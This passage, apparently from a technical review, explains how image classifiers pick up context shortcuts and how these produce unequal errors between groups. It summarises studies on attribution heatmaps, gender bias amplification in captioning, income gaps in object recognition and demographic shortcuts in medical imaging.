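A heatmap can't highlight a shortcut that is missing from the test image. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They added a red square to the training photographs of sheep and trained a ResNet-18, which then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. For one of these mistakes, they used Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a heatmap from the last convolutional layer, and it mainly highlighted the sheep.

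Their own method highlights parts of the training images instead. It first measures how closely a training image $x_i$ is related to a test image $x_t$:

$$S(x_i, x_t) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x_i),\; \nabla_\theta L(x_t)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ describes how the loss on that image changes with the network's weights $\theta$. If $S$ is near 1, learning from the training image also improves the answer for the test image. The new heatmap shows how much $S$ would change with each pixel of the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was another sheep, and its heatmap was brightest on the red square.

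They also checked the method on ordinary images. They kept only the top 20% of pixels in a training image, blanked out the rest and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the related test image fell by 0.08 on average. When they kept a random 20% of pixels instead, it rose by 0.08.

This is a sensible answer to the blind spot, but the demonstration starts from a mistake by the network. The network made many mistakes because the researchers had left the red square out of the test images. A test set that shared the bias would produce few, as with Barlow and NeuronTune. In a larger experiment, the researchers put the square on a growing share of dog photographs and found that the heatmaps increasingly highlighted it. Its test images were ships with the same square added, so the shortcut was again easy to see.

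### Blank corners and filtered images

Some shortcuts, such as the camera traces that can cover a whole photograph, never show up as a bright patch in a heatmap. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) look for these shortcuts without heatmaps. They build on a test that trains a CNN on only a small, seemingly blank corner of each image. If the CNN does better than chance, the corners must contain some clue to the class. In earlier experiments that they describe, a CNN identified people in a face dataset from a corner 20 pixels wide with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for guessing.

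Many images have no blank corner, so Erukude and colleagues filter whole images instead. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes fine noise. A wavelet transform separates coarse patterns from fine detail. They trained a new VGG16 network on each filtered version of six datasets, reasoning that filtering damages the visible content more than it damages hidden traces. If accuracy doesn't fall, they take it as a sign of bias.

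| Dataset | Original | Wavelet | Median | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (part of ImageNet) | 59% | 50% | 55% | 49.5% |
| Natural Images | 85% | 72.8% | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| Caltech 20 | 36.6% | 35% | 39% | 36% |
| Lung CT scans | 70% | 69% | 69% | 70.5% |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yale Faces | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% |

Accuracy fell for the first two datasets, which come from many sources, and mostly held up for the others. That matches the theory, but the results also have simpler explanations. An object on a plain turntable may still be easy to recognise after filtering. Yale Faces has only 165 images, so its test set has about 25, and a ten-point rise means two or three more faces recognised correctly. The blank-corner test is much more convincing, because the corner contains no object to recognise.

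Both tests also involve training new networks, so they evaluate the dataset rather than any particular network. The researchers warn that a negative result doesn't rule out bias.

### How much is a clean heatmap worth?

Suppose 30% of networks rely on some shortcut. When the shortcut is visible in the test photographs, the heatmaps look suspicious for 80% of those networks and for 20% of the networks with no shortcut. A clean set of heatmaps then lowers the chance of a shortcut from 30% to $0.06/(0.06 + 0.56) \approx 10\%$, which is useful but doesn't rule one out.

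Now suppose that the shortcut is a blur, or that the test photographs don't contain it. The heatmaps may then look suspicious 20% of the time whether or not the network has a shortcut, so clean heatmaps would leave the chance of a shortcut at 30%. Someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't tell which situation they are in.

A clean heatmap shows only that, for this photograph and this class, this method assigned little importance to anything outside the object. The surroundings may still matter, as they did for the unit that fired on the fur of oxen but depended on the grass around them.

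A suspicious heatmap isn't proof either. With the same invented numbers, it raises the chance of a shortcut to 63%, so more than a third of such alarms would be false. But the heatmap shows which feature to suspect, and researchers can then test that feature directly, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they added the tag from the horse photos to a photo of a Ferrari.

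## How do context features produce unfair errors between groups of people?

Context can cause unequal errors in two ways. It can stand in for a person's group, as when a captioning network writes "woman" because it relies on the kitchen instead of the cook. The context a network relies on may also be missing from one group's photographs. A network that uses bathrooms to recognize toothbrushes will do worse for households without a bathroom, even if it encodes nothing about who lives there.

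### Equal evidence, unequal errors

Suppose a network adds an object score to a context score and labels an image "toothbrush" if the total is above zero. For real toothbrushes, the object score is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, whoever owns them. The context score is +1 in a bathroom and −1 anywhere else. The total therefore averages 2 in bathrooms and 0 elsewhere, so the network recognises 97.7% of toothbrushes in bathrooms and 50% elsewhere.

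Group A takes 90% of its toothbrush photographs in bathrooms, and group B takes 40%. With a miss rate of 2.3% in bathrooms and 50% elsewhere, group A's overall miss rate is $0.9 \times 2.3\% + 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 7\%$, and group B's is $0.4 \times 2.3\% + 0.6 \times 50\% \approx 31\%$.

| Toothbrushes missed | Group A | Group B | All photographs, if 80% come from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and context scores | 7.0% | 30.9% | 11.8% |
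| Object score alone | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The toothbrushes are equally recognisable, and within either setting the two groups have the same miss rate. The gap comes entirely from how often each group's photographs show the usual setting. A simple check on real data is to compare the groups within one setting. If a gap remains, context can't be the whole explanation.

Ignoring the context closes the gap, but it more than doubles group A's misses and raises the overall miss rate.

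### Guessing gender from the scene

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied networks that predict what is happening in a photograph and whether a man or a woman is involved. They used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with activities, and COCO, a collection labelled with objects and captions. For each activity or object $o$, they computed the share of men:

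$$b(o, \text{man}) = \frac{c(o, \text{man})}{c(o, \text{man}) + c(o, \text{woman})}$$

where $c$ counts how often the two occur together. They then compared this share in the training labels with the share in the network's predictions on new photographs.

Men did 33% of the cooking in the training set but only 16% in the predictions. On average, the predictions exaggerated the existing gender skew by 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities and 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object. Where at least 70% of the people were of one gender, the skew grew by 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 points for objects. However, it grew for only 46% of all the activities and 66% of all the objects.

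A network can exaggerate a skew just by guessing sensibly. Suppose 67 of 100 cooks are women, the person is hard to make out in half the photographs of each gender, and the network answers "woman" whenever it can't tell. It will then label about 84 of the 100 cooks as women, close to what Zhao and colleagues found. These guesses maximise its accuracy on the unclear photographs, but every error falls on a man. (The half is invented, so the match doesn't prove that this is what happened.)

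Zhao and colleagues adjusted the scores over the whole test set until most gender ratios were near those in training. This reduced the average exaggeration on test images by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the correction assumes that new photographs should have the same ratios, and it doesn't change the network's features. It can also produce the right number of male cooks while misidentifying which cooks are men.

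Image captions make individual errors easier to see. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, tested a captioning model that combines a CNN with a language model. Its training photographs from COCO showed about three men for every woman. The table gives the share of captions that used the right gender, the wrong one, or a neutral word such as "person":

| Training method | Photographs of women (right, wrong, neutral) | Photographs of men (right, wrong, neutral) |
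|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46%, 34%, 20% | 75%, 4%, 21% |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 48%, 34%, 19% | 76%, 4%, 20% |
| Extra weight on gender words | 61%, 30%, 10% | 88%, 7%, 5% |
| Equalizer | 57%, 13%, 30% | 59%, 5%, 36% |

The standard captioning model misidentified the gender of women eight times as often as that of men. Some of these errors correlate with the objects in the scene. For photographs with motorcycles, 40% of the mentions of people in human captions were male, compared with 81% in the model's captions. For photographs with umbrellas, the female share rose from 40% in human captions to 64% in the model's.

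The model mentioned women too rarely in captions of kitchen photographs, contrary to the stereotype that associates women with kitchens. Human captions mentioned 0.95 women for every man, but the model's captions mentioned only 0.59. A general tendency to write "man" may have outweighed any effect of the kitchen context.

To see which parts of an image the model relied on, Burns and colleagues covered one part at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct gender word fell. The most important part was on the person 43% of the time, compared with 21% for a randomly chosen point.

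Their own method, Equalizer, adds two penalties to training. The first uses a copy $I'$ of the photograph with the person masked out, and penalises

$$\big|P(\text{woman} \mid I') - P(\text{man} \mid I')\big|$$

so that the surroundings alone shouldn't favour either word. The second penalises hesitation between the two words when the person is visible. Equalizer cut the wrong answers for women from 34% to 13%, partly by using neutral words more often. For men, it used the right gender word less often than the standard model did.

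The labels are also flawed, because they come from captions by people who sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender wasn't visible. A network that guesses gender from the snow may be copying the annotators' guesses.

### Why balanced labels weren't enough

Training on equal numbers of women and men hardly changed the captions. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found that balancing women and men within each object or activity didn't work either, though it seems more promising.

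They trained ResNet-50 to predict only objects or activities, then trained a second classifier to guess the person's gender from those predictions. Its accuracy is the model leakage, $\lambda_M$. The dataset leakage, $\lambda_D$, is the accuracy of a similar classifier that uses the true labels. Since a network makes mistakes, the researchers randomly changed true labels until they were as inaccurate as the network's predictions, with an accuracy score of $a$. They defined bias amplification as

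$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

| Training data | Leakage from true labels | Leakage from predictions | $\Delta$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

After balancing, the true labels predicted gender barely better than chance (50%), yet the networks' predictions still revealed it. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of women and men cooking, and children are often present. The network may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often across the whole dataset, the network will wrongly answer "cooking" more often for women than for men. Researchers can't balance a dataset for features it doesn't label, and COCO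 labels only 80 kinds of object.

When the researchers blacked out a box around each person in COCO, the leakage from predictions was still 64.0%, so the surroundings carry information about gender. But the size of $\Delta$ may be misleading, because some of it could come from giving the second classifier the network's raw scores, which contain more detail than the yes-or-no labels used for $\lambda_D$. Leakage also isn't an error rate. A network could reveal gender through slightly different scores without making more errors for one group than the other.

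Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which a critic learns to predict gender from a layer's activations while the main network learns to make those predictions fail. Using this method on the last convolutional layer reduced $\Delta$ from 9.9 to 4.6 on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu. The networks' F1 scores, which combine missed labels and false alarms, fell by 1.2 points on COCO and 2.3 on imSitu.

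### Homes without the usual setting

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems, including those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. A system got credit if human judges thought any of its top five answers matched the object.

Average accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Based on examples they looked at, DeVries and colleagues attributed these gaps to differences between places in how objects such as dish soap look and in the surroundings where objects such as toothbrushes appear. They also showed that three popular training datasets contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East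 Asia.

A follow-up suggests that context is only a modest part of the problem. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, had annotators compare about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical images of each object. The annotators marked differences in features such as texture, lighting and background. For each feature, the researchers computed

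$$\frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{feature})}{P(\text{feature})}$$

which is positive if the feature is more common among a model's mistakes than among all photographs. A CLIP model's accuracy was 25.7 points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. Its mistakes for low-income homes were most strongly associated with unusual texture, objects partly hidden from view, and dark lighting. Background was the leading feature for bathrooms and showers in Africa, with scores of 1.1 and 1.2.

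The measure favours rare features, though. A feature's score can reach 9 if annotators mark it in 10% of photographs, but only 1 if they mark it in half. Background was among the features they marked most often and texture was much rarer, so the ranking probably understates the role of background. Even so, dish soap that looks unfamiliar would be hard to recognise in any room.

### Race in medical images

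In medical imaging, a network might use a patient's group as a clue to the diagnosis. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe they can't identify race from such images.

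The researchers tested simple explanations and mostly ruled them out. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. They also divided chest X-rays into a 3 by 3 grid and found that removing any one square made little difference, while in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Checking where units fire would therefore probably not find this information in one place.

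The result doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including at new institutions. The networks predicted race less accurately, and these predictions didn't transfer well and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

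Predicting race from an image shows that the image contains information about race, but not that a network trained to find disease uses that information or makes mistakes because of it.

### Does an encoded attribute cause the errors?

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested this by changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute and measuring what happens to its errors. Their main example was age, in networks that detect fluid around the lungs (effusion) on chest X-rays:

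1. Give the network a second output that predicts the patient's age.
2. Train many versions. In some, the age output pushes the shared layers to encode age more strongly, and in others it pushes them to encode age less.
3. Freeze each network and train a new predictor on its features to measure how much information about age remains.
4. Check whether the versions that encode age more strongly also have larger differences in error rates between ages.

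The researchers trained 125 networks on the original data. Those that encoded age more strongly tended to be slightly less fair, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between encoding and unfairness. They then removed training images to widen the age difference between patients with and without the disease to about 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they removed the age difference instead, they found no significant correlation.

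Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on the balanced data had an average disparity in performance of 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on the biased data. How well one can decode age from a network is therefore weak evidence of whether it is unfair, unless one also knows about its training data.

The test also found evidence of a shortcut based on race in networks that detect an enlarged heart. It found no clear shortcut in a skin-condition classifier. The classifier encoded age strongly and recognised acne much less reliably in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no consistent effect on this gap. Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning doesn't seem to be the cause. That may be too strong, because the correlation was 0.18, close to the 0.22 they counted as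 evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found closer links between encoding and unfairness. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex combined). In the five combinations of task and attribute they highlight, how well the attribute could be decoded from a network correlated with the gap in error rates between groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82.

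This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' result, because networks trained on the same dataset may be less fair when they encode age more, even though networks trained on different datasets encode it equally and differ greatly in fairness. But Yang and colleagues' correlations are weaker evidence of causation than Brown and colleagues' deliberate changes, because Yang and colleagues' networks differed in training settings that could affect both encoding and fairness.

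Several correction methods worked well on new patients from the same source. Standard networks' rates of missing an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

A network's accuracy in Boston predicted its accuracy at other hospitals well, but its fairness in Boston often didn't predict its fairness elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five and positive but weak in three. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. Yang and colleagues also found that networks that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals, so reducing this encoding may still help.

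No single measurement can establish whether context features produce unfair errors between groups. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical image features, combines probes for encoded attributes, comparisons of error rates and causal analysis.

### Removing a feature can hurt some groups

In the toothbrush example, ignoring the bathroom raised the overall miss rate because the object score was noisy. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can do harm even when the core features determine the answer exactly.

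In their simplest case, the correct answer is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are core features. The spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many models fit this example, and the researchers choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, because gradient descent tends towards such solutions.

Without $s$, that model predicts $2z_1$ and ignores $z_2$, which never varied in training. With $s$, it spreads the weight and predicts

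$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

If $\alpha = 2$, this is exactly right, and removing $s$ would harm any group in which $z_2$ varies. If $\alpha = -2$, the error is twice as large as without $s$, and removing $s$ would help the same group. The training example can't distinguish the two cases, because its values of $s$ and $y$ are the same in both.

They also trained a small two-layer network on 1,000 CelebA photographs to detect lipstick, with and without an extra input stating whether the person wore earrings:

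| People in the photographs | Share of test set | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lipstick or earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the input helped where earrings were misleading and hurt where they were a good clue. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs 26 points for a small group against 11 points for a group nearly five times as large. In a related test, removing hair colour as a second extra input lowered accuracy on people with only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%, which suggests the network relied more on the remaining spurious input.

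These groups are combinations of attributes, not demographic groups. The earrings stayed visible in the photographs, so the experiment removed a label rather than a feature inside a CNN. Switching off a background unit could have similar side effects, but this experiment doesn't test that.

The loss can sometimes be avoided. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then used these labels to help train a network without that input. Overall accuracy recovered to 83.2%, and accuracy on people with only earrings stayed at 58.7%.

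### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A network may use different shortcuts for different people, and an average heatmap would blend these shortcuts. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (August 2026) try to separate them. Their method compares the network under audit with a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and with a network that predicts the sensitive attribute, such as sex.

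For each photograph, they make a heatmap for each network, divide it into a grid and rank the cells by importance. Call the three lists of ranks $u$ (audited), $w$ (reference) and $v$ (attribute). They subtract from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear model can predict from $w$, and correlate the remainders:

$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\big)$$

A high correlation means that the audited network relies on the same parts of the image as the attribute network, beyond what the task explains. The cells' contributions to the correlation form a map for each photograph, and a clustering step groups photographs with similar maps.

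One study tested ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on five datasets with strong, deliberately planted correlations. In the chest X-rays, most training images with effusion came from women and most without it came from men. Some of the resulting maps highlighted the shadow of the breast or areas below the lungs. For hair colour in CelebA, of the ten photographs that best matched one of the transformer's groups, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. The network misclassified nine of the ten.

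Training on balanced data reduced the difference in accuracy between ResNet-50's best and worst groups from 41 to 12 points on the X-rays and from 28 to 5 on CelebA. This is much more encouraging than Wang and colleagues' result, but here the researchers had introduced the main correlation themselves, so they knew exactly what to balance. The audit also requires labels for the sensitive attribute, so it can locate a suspected shortcut based on sex but not one based on an attribute nobody has recorded.

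The maps are useful for choosing which photographs to inspect. The fifth of photographs that the method rated riskiest contained well over a fifth of the errors. The evidence that the highlighted areas cause those errors is weaker. Covering the eighth of each image with the strongest shortcut evidence often maintained or improved accuracy, but the gap between groups shrank in some cases and grew in others. Weakening those areas inside the network while strengthening task-relevant areas reduced the gap more consistently.
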